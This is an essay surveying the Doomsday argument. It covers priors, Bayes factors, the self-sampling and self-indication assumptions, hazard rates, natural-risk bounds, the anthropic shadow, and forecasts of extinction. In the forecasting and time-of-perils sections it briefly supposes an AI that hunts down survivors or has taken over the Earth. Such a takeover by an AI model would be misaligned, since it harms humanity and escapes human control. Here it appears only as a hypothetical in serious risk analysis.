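If any single prior reflects an opinion, perhaps an ignorant person should not have just one. Benétreau-Dupin finds it suspicious that Gott's calculation always produces a prediction. He shows that it would produce one even if we assumed that we live at the very beginning of history instead of at a random point in it. We seem to be learning something from nothing. He blames this on trying to express ignorance as one precise set of probabilities.

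He follows the philosopher James Joyce, who represents a person's state of belief by a family of probability distributions. Each member is an ordinary prior, which we update by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If some make a vast future probable and others make it improbable, she has no opinion either way. Under Joyce's decision rule, she must prefer one action to another only if every member favours it.

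We can treat the three priors in the table above as a small set. Before the update, they give a probability between 50 and 99 percent to a total above 10 trillion. Afterwards, they give between 1 and 50 percent. This person cannot say how probable a vast future is, but she has learned something. The update lowered the odds of such a total by the same factor under each prior, and none of them now makes it more likely than not.

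Benétreau-Dupin hopes for a stronger result, that the argument yields no prediction at all. His family of priors is too narrow for that, since every prior in it implies that N is very probably below 20 times our birth rank. He would have to add priors much more favourable to a vast future.

Adding priors to the family can make it too wide to be useful. Suppose it includes priors giving a vast future any probability between zero and one, however close to either end. Then neither our birth rank nor any other evidence would yield a prediction. Even if we discovered that an asteroid was probably going to hit the Earth, some priors in the family would still give a vast future a probability close to one. Benétreau-Dupin writes that a set of priors can converge as evidence accumulates, which is true if the set leaves out the most extreme priors. But deciding which priors are too extreme takes some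 knowledge of the world.

### What a growing population tells us

Everyone knows more than their birth rank. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz compares humanity to a population of bacteria that has doubled every hour for several days and now numbers 100 million. If you had to guess how many bacteria would ever live, you would expect the growth to continue for a while, so you would not give every total the same probability. By the same reasoning, he argues, the past growth of the human population favours futures with many more people.

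Schwarz adds that we also know the exponential growth will soon end, and that it is very hard to say what all this evidence together implies. The record of growth is evidence against a gradual decline in population from now on. It is much weaker evidence about whether a sudden catastrophe will occur, because a species about to destroy itself in a nuclear war could have grown in exactly the same way until then. To cancel a Bayes factor of 1,000, the growth we have seen would have to be 1,000 times more probable if humanity has a vast future than if it has a short one.

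Bostrom can accept the objection. He replies to a similar one that extra information about ourselves makes no difference unless it bears directly on the hypothesis in question. Population growth does bear on N, so it belongs in the prior along with the evidence about threats. Including it changes the prior, but we then update on our birth rank as before.

Schwarz does show that we cannot simply give a short and a vast future even odds. He also shows that a flat prior is less worrying than people often suppose. If we give equal prior probability to every total number of humans up to 10^100, and our birth rank is 50 billion, the posterior probability that we are in the first half of all humans is over 99 percent.

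Schwarz then describes a case in which even odds are reasonable. We have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will guarantee that humanity survives on several planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has measured that digit yet, so before considering our birth rank, we should give each outcome a probability of 50 percent. If 100 billion humans would ever be born in the first case and 100 trillion in the second, updating on our birth rank makes it 99.9 percent probable that the digit is even. Schwarz thinks this is unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree, because our place in history seems to have nothing to do with the digits of a physical constant.

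Northcott uses a similar case in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*. Astronomers discover an asteroid that will arrive in a few days and has a 50 percent chance of destroying all human life. The Doomsday argument either changes that figure, which overrides good measurements, or leaves it alone and is irrelevant. Northcott adds a second asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Mars. The physical evidence is the same for both, yet the argument would change only the probability for Earth.

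At least in Leslie's version, the argument raises the probability of a collision, not lowers it as Northcott believes. The argument supplies a likelihood, which is highest for the smallest total number of people. If 60 billion people will have lived should the asteroid hit, and 100 trillion should it miss, the probability of a collision rises from 50 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Northcott instead takes the argument to predict that humanity will last much longer than a few days, and he treats this prediction as a rival to the astronomers' estimate, with each weighted by how certain it is. Correcting this mistake does not make the dilemma any less serious.

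Northcott thinks the argument can be of interest only where the empirical probability is uncertain, as it is for nuclear war. But Leslie's calculation treats a rough estimate of 5 percent and a precise measurement of 5 percent as the same prior, and our birth rank multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. A vague prior only makes it harder to see that the result is strange. These cases therefore give us a reason to doubt the factor of 1/N itself, which no choice of prior can remove.

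### Whether random sampling is an empirical claim

Sober attacks that factor directly. Nothing assigned us at random to a place in human history, so he sees no reason to calculate as if something had. He accepts comparisons with balls in an urn when some chance process resembles the draw. The assumption of random sampling also has testable consequences, and he argues that it fails the tests.

Gott's rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last for more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that history shows anything like this. The rule also implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found instead that, within groups of related organisms, the chance that a genus or family will go extinct does not depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen's data do not concern species, but they show that biologists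 have to investigate how past duration relates to future duration. Sober also asks why we should ignore the lifespans of other species when we estimate our own.

The New York plays that Gott used as a test seem to support him. By 2002, 38 of the 44 had closed, and a referee of Sober's paper worked out how far through its run each had been on the day Gott chose. Twenty were in the first half and 18 in the second, and the other counts were about as even. Sober suggests that plays may be unusual in that the longer they have already run, the longer they will continue. But if Caves is right about large groups, we should expect this even spread whatever the plays' usual lifespans.

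Caves believes that Gott's rule is our best option only when we can't identify any relevant timescale. His example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. In 1996 Gott predicted, with 95 percent confidence, that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Under Gott's rule, they had about a 10 percent chance of winning by then, compared with 26 percent if every team had an equal chance each year. One win is weak evidence, but the second method takes into account that about thirty teams compete every year. Humanity also has obvious relevant timescales, such as the typical lifespan of a mammalian species and how long the Earth will stay habitable.

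Sober's test of Leslie's version is more ingenious but less convincing. If you are equally likely to be at any point in a group's history, on average you will be there sooner after its founding if the group is short-lived. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. If the two were equally old, Leslie's reasoning would imply that the numismatists will disband first. Nobody believes that the order in which one person joins organisations predicts the order in which they disappear.

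Leslie's defenders can reply that Sober's example breaks the no-outsider requirement, because Sober existed before he joined either association and could have outlived one of them without joining it. Bostrom also denies that SSA describes any physical process. In his words, "We don't postulate a time-travelling stochastic stork!" SSA is a rule about how confident to be, which is much harder to test than a claim about how long regimes or species last. Sober's evidence counts strongly against using Gott's rule for everything, but it does not settle whether Leslie's rule is right for humanity.

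### Counting the present twice

Bostrom advises us to build our prior from evidence about nuclear weapons, asteroids and other dangers. We know about these dangers because we live when we do, so this prior may already reflect our place in history. If so, updating on our birth rank as well would be double counting.

Some priors clearly already treat a person's position in history as random. Suppose someone considers every value equally likely for the share of all human births that has already happened. In the range used earlier, she will give only a 1 percent probability to a total above 10 trillion, because less than 1 percent of births would have happened so far. That is the posterior in the last row of the table, so she has already accounted for her position. If she also multiplies by 1/N, the probability falls to 0.01 percent.

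An estimate based on the number of nuclear warheads is harder to classify. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, argues that our ordinary judgements of probability already reflect our place in history. When scientists give the chance of some future disaster, we are entitled to use their figure as a prediction only because we know that we live before the disaster would occur. On this view, an estimated risk of 5 percent already takes the date into account, so we should not adjust it further. Caves similarly says that your prior for how long a thing will last already contains your whole judgement about how much longer it will last if it reaches its present age, so learning that it has reached that age gives you no reason to revise that judgement.

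To answer this, someone who accepts the Doomsday argument needs to separate the evidence about risk from the evidence about birth rank. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom looks for an imaginary situation in which you have all your present evidence about threats, don't know your birth rank, and find the argument's probabilities reasonable. He tries one with a million alien species. You would not know your rank among all intelligent beings, which might be a reason to treat yourself as a random one of them. You would still know that you were about the 60 billionth human, though, so you could refuse to treat your place within your own species as random. Bostrom concedes that this leaves a "loose end" for sceptics.

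A simpler case may come closer to our own situation. A woman with amnesia wakes up in a library that contains a complete history of humanity up to 2026, with full details of its weapons and of every known asteroid. The librarians have removed any later books, so she can't tell whether it is 2026 or a thousand years later. Then they tell her it is 2026. She now has roughly the evidence we have, but she received it in two parts.

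Leslie would have her use the evidence about weapons and asteroids directly to decide what to believe before she learns the date. If that evidence suggested a 5 percent chance of a short future, she should start at 5 percent and then, once she learns how early she is, revise to about 98 percent, assuming totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion people for the short and long futures. Someone who agrees with Dieks would say that she should believe 5 percent *after* she learns the date. To arrive there with a Bayes factor of 1,000, she must have started with odds of 1 to 19,000 for a short future. Bostrom allows for this response in a footnote, where he says that some people would sooner change their minds about the imaginary situation than accept the argument's conclusion.

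Odds of 1 to 19,000 for a short future against a vast one look strange for someone who has just read about the dangers of 2026. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would justify them, because it gives hypotheses more prior weight in proportion to the number of observers they contain. The vast future contains 1,000 times as many people, so SIA would turn odds of 1 to 19 into exactly 1 to 19,000, which cancels the shift towards a short future. Without SIA or a similar principle, Dieks's charge of double counting doesn't clearly apply to a prior built from the evidence about weapons and asteroids.

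## What does the evidence about catastrophe say, and what prior does it support?

We can't get a prior from ignorance alone, so we have to base it on evidence about the dangers humanity faces. That evidence is usually stated as a risk per year or per century, but the Doomsday argument requires a prior over N, the number of people who will ever live. To get from one to the other, we can use the *hazard rate*, which is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given century if it has survived until then. If we assign a hazard rate to every future century, we can calculate the chance of surviving to any date, and we can use a forecast of births to convert dates into values of N.

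### A constant hazard rate

Suppose the hazard rate r, the chance of extinction per century, is constant. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)^n. If r is 15 percent, humanity has a 52 percent chance of lasting 400 years, a 48 percent chance of lasting 450, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 3,000.

At a constant hazard rate of r per century, humanity would survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries on average. Thorstad (2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*) uses this formula to estimate how much the future is worth. A hazard rate of 20 percent gives four more centuries, and 0.1 percent gives nearly a thousand.

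Even a 0.1 percent risk per century is far too high for a vast future. To have an even chance of lasting another ten million years, or 100,000 centuries, humanity would need a risk per century below about 1 in 144,000. For a billion years, it would need to be below about 1 in 14 million. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad says a common error is to focus on cumulative risk instead of risk per period. A 50 percent risk over ten million years may sound high even though it requires a very low risk in every century.

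We can turn a hazard rate into a prior over N. Assume 117 billion births so far and 13.5 billion in each future century, which is the 2022 rate. With a constant hazard rate of 15 percent per century, the chance that N exceeds a trillion is about 1 in 41,000. Every further 13.5 billion births reduce the chance by another 15 percent, so this prior eventually falls much faster than any prior proportional to N^(-a). Someone who believed in such a hazard rate would already consider a vast future very unlikely, even without the Doomsday argument.

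### A dangerous period that ends

Sagan, Leslie and Parfit all expected the danger to pass. We can represent a time of perils by three centuries with a hazard rate of one in six, followed by 100,000 centuries at one in a million. One in six is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of the risk of *existential catastrophe* over the next century. This category is wider than extinction, because it includes disasters that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential, so the figure serves here only as an illustration. The chance of surviving the whole period is:

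(5/6)^3 × (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.58 × 0.90 ≈ 0.52

The 52 percent figure assumes that the risk will certainly fall. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten million years. We therefore multiply 52 percent by our credence that the risk will fall. Someone who is 90 percent confident that it will should put the chance of surviving the whole period at 47 percent, and someone who is 10 percent confident should put it at 5 percent.

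The chance of a very long future depends mainly on how much credence we give to the lowest hazard rates, so it would be a mistake to average the rates first. The person who is 90 percent confident thinks the rate after the third century will probably be one in a million, and nearly all of her 47 percent comes from that possibility. Her average rate for that period is about 1.7 percent, at which humanity would almost certainly die out long before the end.

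The table shows what happens if the fall is certain but its size varies.

| Hazard rate after the first three centuries | Chance of surviving the next 100,000 centuries | Overall chance, with three centuries at 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.0026% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 52% |
| 1 in ten million | 99% | 57% |

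Eliminating all the danger in the first three centuries would multiply the overall chance by only 1.7, raising it to the figure in the middle column. Lowering the long-run hazard rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would multiply the overall chance by about 20,000. The long-run rate therefore matters at least as much as the present danger, though we know far less about it.

This model also gives an unusual prior over N. N will be less than 160 billion if humanity dies out in the three dangerous centuries, and more than 1,350 trillion if it survives the whole period at the present birth rate. When the later rate is one in a million, the prior gives 42 percent to the first outcome, 52 percent to the second, and about 5 percent to everything in between.

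### Natural hazards

The best data concern natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant chance μ of wiping us out each year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A species would have only about a one in a million probability of surviving 200,000 years if the annual chance were 1 in 14,000, and a one in ten probability if it were 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the annual natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count the two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged, the 1 in 87,000 bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

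These bounds are based on likelihoods, so they don't directly give the probability of each rate. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) notes that someone whose prior strongly favoured high extinction rates might still believe in them after seeing the record. But the survival of other species makes such a prior hard to defend. Fossil estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the median lifespan of human-like species is about 970,000 years.

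Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare the bounds with the frequency of known disasters. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur every 17,000 years. That rate would contradict the bound of 1 in 87,000 if each eruption killed everyone. However, the largest eruption of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

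The three bounds are about 0.7 percent, 0.1 percent and 1 in 8,700 per century. All are much lower than one in six but far above the one in a million that we used to get a 52 percent chance of lasting ten million years. Thorstad reports that Ord puts natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of lasting ten million years would be 0.0026 percent, as in the second row of the table, even if humanity eliminated every danger it creates after three centuries.

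The record of other species is not much more encouraging. A mammal species has about a 2 percent chance of lasting ten million years at one fossil-based extinction rate, 0.4 extinctions per million species-years. A much lower rate that biologists inferred from molecular data would give 79 percent, but others have criticised the method. Humans are probably safer than most mammals because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and can eat many things. How much safer we are is a matter of judgement, and so is how well our descendants will be able to protect themselves from asteroids and eruptions.

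The bounds also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or diminished. Modern conditions could make a natural event worse, for example if air travel spread a new disease or if a government mistook an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The record is no guide to dangers that our ancestors never faced, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think are probably greater. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If 0.1 percent of nuclear wars caused extinction, even his lower figure would put the risk that year at more than four times the most cautious annual bound. Kennedy's figure is a personal estimate, though, and the 0.1 percent is only an assumption.

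### Would survivors always find a clean record?

Any species that studies its past will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous that past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we therefore systematically underestimate how often the worst catastrophes happen. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that nobody survived to observe. Thomas quotes an extreme version of the argument, published by Max Tegmark and Bostrom in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long doesn't let us reject the idea that something sterilises a typical region of space every thousand years.

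Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could weaken their bounds. They assumed that a species must take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its own past. If that step is equally likely to happen each year, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however long the step takes on average, because species that take it despite a high risk of extinction usually do so early. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million years. The few species that take it will usually do so within a few thousand years, so they will find a record much shorter than 200,000 years.

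The record is uninformative only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, because then everyone who could examine the record would find a long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have been flexible.

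Thomas rejects the idea of an anthropic shadow. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. He examines an example from Ćirković and colleagues in which a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in each period, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. In histories where life survives, eruptions happen in only about 1 in 11 periods, so survivors who estimated the eruption rate directly from their own record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

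The arithmetic is right, but it ignores how rare such survivors would be. Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and we want to know whether the true rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. If we take survival for granted, this record is about 4 times more probable at the higher rate. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times more probable at the lower rate, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by a factor of about 72. One head in 11 tosses of a coin of unknown bias would give the same factor.

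Thomas finds the same omission in the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The models take as given that humans survived long enough to study their past, but this survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once we include that evidence, the original bounds need no correction, even if the step takes exactly 200,000 years.

He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence doesn't depend on what happens here. She would surely take our long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth with the same information should agree with her, since he knows nothing that she doesn't, except which of the two he is.

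This is persuasive if the Martian was going to study the Earth whatever happened to it, but less so if she searched many planets for one with survivors. Thomas discusses a similar contrast. If we seek out centenarians, we learn little about their diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. We would learn much more if we had chosen the same people when they were young. With enough planets, some would have observers even if most suffered frequent catastrophes, so it's debatable which case we are in. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. The bound on natural risk is much the same on either view, unless science required a nearly fixed time to develop.

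### Forecasts of extinction this century

We have no long record of the dangers from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so estimates of their risks rest mostly on judgement. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament collected many such estimates between June and October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 1 percent. For a catastrophe that need not kill everyone, the median was 20 percent among experts and 9 percent among superforecasters.

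Others have given much higher figures. Thorstad cites a 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls estimating a 33 percent chance of extinction from AI alone. People who attend such conferences or write about these dangers may be more worried than other specialists, so it is hard to know how representative their estimates are.

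The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a survey in May and June 2026. They concern a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, not extinction. Respondents considered scenarios with different speeds of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it remains a capable assistant.

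If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10 percent. The figure for AI falls to 2 percent if progress is slow. The Institute calculated what share of the total risk each respondent attributed to AI, and the median among experts was about 67 percent in the rapid scenario and 30 percent in the slow one. Respondents disagreed about what counts as a separate danger. Those who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming involved in almost every path to catastrophe.

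To estimate the risk of extinction from these figures, we need to know how likely a catastrophe on this scale would be to kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the median extinction estimate was 30 percent of the median catastrophe estimate among experts, and 11 percent among superforecasters. Applying those proportions to the 2026 forecast of 15 percent gives a 1.7 to 4.5 percent chance of extinction by 2100. This conversion is rough because the two groups of experts were different and the proportion may depend on the cause. Participants in the 2022 tournament thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Alexander suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

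Superforecasters earned their good record on questions that were settled fairly quickly, and no one can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so we can't say which group's estimate is more accurate. The disagreement also matters less than it seems. Changing the model's risk from one in six to 1 percent per century, with everything else the same, raises the chance of surviving the whole period from 52 to 88 percent.

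### Will the risk fall?

The forecasts stop at 2100, but most of the period in the model comes after that. Thorstad doubts that later centuries will be much safer. People who fear extinction this century mostly do so because new technology has given us the means to destroy ourselves. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise unless humanity learns to manage it.

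Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that they explain neither why this should happen nor how it would reduce the risk enough. He uses greater international unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to act on behalf of everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so reducing the risk would become about 20 times as important to it. This stronger motive could reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of 20. But a fall from one in six to one in a million is a reduction by a factor of almost 170,000, and Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how wisdom would achieve it.

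He thinks the best argument for a fall comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In this model:

hazard rate = δ × C^ε / H^β

C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and the other symbols are constants. As people grow richer, further consumption benefits them less and survival becomes more valuable, so a society that uses its resources optimally will put more and more of them into safety. The hazard rate may rise for a time, but it eventually falls exponentially towards zero if consumption doesn't increase it much faster than safety measures reduce it.

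An exponential fall in the hazard rate would make long-term survival much more likely. If the rate started at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, because later centuries would add less and less to the total risk.

Thorstad replies that the dangers people fear most, from AI and engineered diseases, grow with technology, not with consumption. Spending more on safety might not reduce them, and safety research can create new dangers. For instance, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. He also doubts that societies will spend the optimal amount, because each country would prefer others to pay for reducing global risks and most of the people who would benefit have not yet been born.

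Parfit thought humanity's dangerous period could end because people could settle other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would greatly reduce natural risk, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But he thinks it offers little help to someone who puts the total risk at one in six and the natural risk at one in 10,000. A few settlers on Mars would probably not survive a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries instead of three, the overall chance of survival in our model would fall from 52 percent to about 2 percent.

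This underestimates what settlement could contribute. Settlement may do little to get humanity through the dangerous period, but if natural risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per century, that risk alone would probably prevent a vast future. Settlement is one of the few proposals that could plausibly reduce it by a factor of 100. A vast future may therefore require us both to control our own technology within a few centuries and to become much less vulnerable to nature over a much longer time.

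Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but he shows only that three arguments for it are inconclusive. To conclude that it is probably false, he must also assume that the risk will stay high unless someone can explain why it would fall. That assumption is also a prediction about a distant future for which we have no data. He leaves open one route to safety, in which AI helps to put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all the risks. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), he more cautiously calls the hypothesis "a questionable empirical assumption". His objections are good reasons not to be 90 percent confident that the risk will fall to one in a million, but they don't justify being 99.9 percent confident that it won't.

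People who think the present risk is low face the same question, because a constant hazard rate of 1 percent, or even 0.1 percent, would rule out a future of ten million years almost as surely as a rate of one in six.

### The range of reasonable priors

The next table shows the chance of surviving the three dangerous centuries and the 100,000 centuries after them. The rows use the tournament's two extinction estimates and Ord's figure as the hazard rate for each of the first three centuries. The columns show different credences that the rate will then fall to one in a million per century.

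| Hazard rate in the first three centuries | 10% credence in the fall | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (superforecasters) | 9% | 44% | 79% | 88% |
| 6% (experts) | 8% | 38% | 68% | 75% |
| 1 in 6 (Ord, all existential catastrophes) | 5% | 26% | 47% | 52% |

The figures vary by less than a factor of two within each column but by about a factor of ten within each row, so the chance of a vast future depends more on whether the risk will fall than on the forecasts for this century. Every figure assumes a later rate of 1 in a million. If that rate were 1 in 100,000, all of them would be about 60 percent lower.

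The evidence makes some priors difficult to defend, but it does not support any single one. The 95 percent that Mogensen and Bostrom give to a vast future in their example is higher than anything in the table, and it requires both a low present risk and near certainty that the later risk will be tiny. Someone who put the chance of lasting ten million years at one in a million would have to be almost certain that the risk will never fall far enough.

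Updating on our birth rank under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) would outweigh all of these differences. Suppose that the birth rate stays at its present level and that humanity, if it survives the 100,000 centuries, ends soon after them. A prior of 52 percent for surviving that long falls to about 1 in 8,000. Even the most optimistic prior in the table, 88 percent, falls to about 0.3 percent.

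### From survival to a good future

A prior over N does not cover how well people will live. The chance of a long and good future is the chance of a long future multiplied by the chance that it will be good if it happens. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) draws a similar distinction between *Surviving*, the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, and *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if we avoid that.

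They argue that we are closer to the maximum for Surviving than for Flourishing. As an invented example, suppose Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing, the average value of the future if we survive, is 10 percent of the best we could achieve. The expected value is then 8 percent of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16 percent.

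*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large, visible and close, or if the ship has a good navigation system aimed at it. Similarly, we might reach a near-ideal future if many different futures would qualify, or if people can work out what to aim for and want to achieve it. If few futures qualify and nobody aims for them, survival will probably not be enough to reach one.

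The main objection to working on Flourishing is that we may not know how to improve it. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, says that it is probably less tractable than Surviving, though larger in scale and more neglected. According to a forum post, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he considers low tractability the strongest argument against his position. This objection is to his view of what we should work on, and it doesn't show that the future will be any better than he expects.

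Flourishing is also an average, so it doesn't show how likely a good future is. A value of 10 percent could mean a one in ten chance of the best possible future and a nine in ten chance of a worthless one. It could also mean that we are certain to get a future one tenth as good as the best, in which everyone might have an excellent life. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value would be barren. He suggests that our own world, even without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value. The chance of a good future could therefore be high by ordinary standards and very low by the standard of the best we could achieve. Choosing between those standards is a moral judgement, and we could not learn how often either is met from any record of other civilisations.

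Ord's one-in-six estimate includes catastrophes that would leave people alive in a permanently ruined world. If we use it as the risk of extinction, we underestimate how many people will live, because a ruined world could still have a large population. If we then multiply the resulting 52 percent by the chance that survivors avoid such a world, we count the same ruined futures twice.

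## Does the fact that one exists at all cancel the inference?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our birth rank reduces a 52 percent chance of a vast future to about 1 in 8,000. Many critics accept that calculation but think it leaves out the evidence that you exist at all. They argue that your existence favours a vast future exactly as strongly as your birth rank counts against it. Their argument rests on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives hypotheses more prior weight in proportion to the number of observers they contain.

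### How the cancellation works

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares a short history of 200 billion people with a long one of 200 trillion. The long history contains 1,000 times as many people, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000, but your particular birth rank is also 1,000 times less probable if that history is true. With a prior of 5 percent for the short history, the odds change as follows.

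| What you take into account | Odds of the short history to the long one |
|---|---|
| Evidence about catastrophe | 1 to 19 |
| You exist (SIA) | 1 to 19,000 |
| You are about the 60 billionth person | 1 to 19 |

The same thing happens with any number of possible totals. SIA multiplies the prior for each total by N, and your birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, so for every N of at least your rank:

posterior ∝ prior × N × 1/N = prior

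Your rank still rules out totals smaller than itself, but it has no other effect.

Bostrom traces the history of this reply in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*. Dennis Dieks proposed something like it in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page first showed in 1994 that the two effects cancel exactly. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found this independently in 1999.

The cancellation leaves you with your original prior, which may not be hopeful. Someone who expects a constant 15 percent risk of extinction per century will still think a vast future very unlikely. Kopf, Krtouš and Page themselves list disease, overpopulation and destructive technology among the reasons why human history might end soon.

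### Two priors

In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page explain the cancellation by comparing two roads that run north to south, which we can suppose have 10 houses and 1,000 houses. If you choose a road by tossing a coin, you have a 50 percent chance of choosing the short one. If you instead choose one of the 1,010 houses at random, the chance that it is on the short road is only about 1 percent. If you then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end, that chance rises to 50 percent, the same as with the coin toss, because each road has exactly one such house.

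The Doomsday argument is right that the house's position is evidence for the short road. But this evidence only brings the short road's probability back to what you would have given it before you thought about houses.

In the same way, there are two priors over N. The *history prior* is the probability that human history will contain N people in total, regardless of who you are. The *observer prior* is the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people. If you are equally likely to be anyone in two equally probable histories, then:

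observer prior ∝ N × history prior

Dividing the observer prior by N gives the history prior. The Doomsday argument makes a vast future less probable than our risk estimates imply only if we use those estimates as the observer prior.

Forecasts of catastrophe look much more like history priors. The experts who gave a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100 were presumably thinking about what weapons and diseases might do, and had no reason to give extra weight to more populous futures. Leslie and Bostrom can agree with this, but they deny that we have to multiply by N before taking our birth rank into account. Every history under consideration contains people, so on their view our existence does not favour any one of them over the others. Kopf, Krtouš and Page concede that they haven't proved the Doomsday argument wrong. They claim only that it is unnecessary for someone who starts with the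 history prior, which they consider more basic.

They also show that the conclusion can follow from a weaker assumption than SIA, namely that your birth rank is independent of N except that it cannot be larger than N. They admit that even this assumption is unrealistic for people who know about nuclear weapons, since the existence of such weapons might make a very large N less probable. But the existence of nuclear weapons is ordinary evidence about catastrophe and belongs in the prior, so it doesn't bring back the Doomsday argument.

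### Could you have failed to exist?

Leslie objected that SIA treats us as if we had once been immaterial souls hoping for bodies, with a better chance of getting one if more bodies were going to exist. Olum tries to show that the reasoning doesn't depend on this picture.

He starts from a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom think you should be 99 percent sure that the coin landed heads, while Olum thinks the probability is one half.

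Olum compares this with two experiments on people who already exist. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks subjects at random from a huge pool, ten if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks you, you should be 99 percent sure of tails, because tails made you 100 times more likely to be picked. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then brings the probability back to one half. In the second experiment, she guarantees you a place and picks the other subjects at random. Your participation is then no evidence about the coin, so being in one of the first ten rooms should make you 99 percent sure of heads.

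Both sides should agree about these two experiments, but they disagree about which one is more like being created. Olum chooses the first, because it treats all the subjects alike. In the second, at most nine other people could have the same guarantee as you, and if the coin lands tails, the remaining 990 must be there by chance.

Bostrom replies that the first experiment also differs from creation because someone in the pool can find out that the experimenter passed her over, whereas nobody can find out that she doesn't exist. He thinks SIA would be correct if a messenger had picked you from all possible people, checked whether you existed and reported back, but in fact only people who exist ever ask the question.

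That difference is real, but it may not matter. Thomas argued, using volcanic eruptions as his case, that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had any other. If he is right, your existence can still be evidence even though you could not have observed your own absence.

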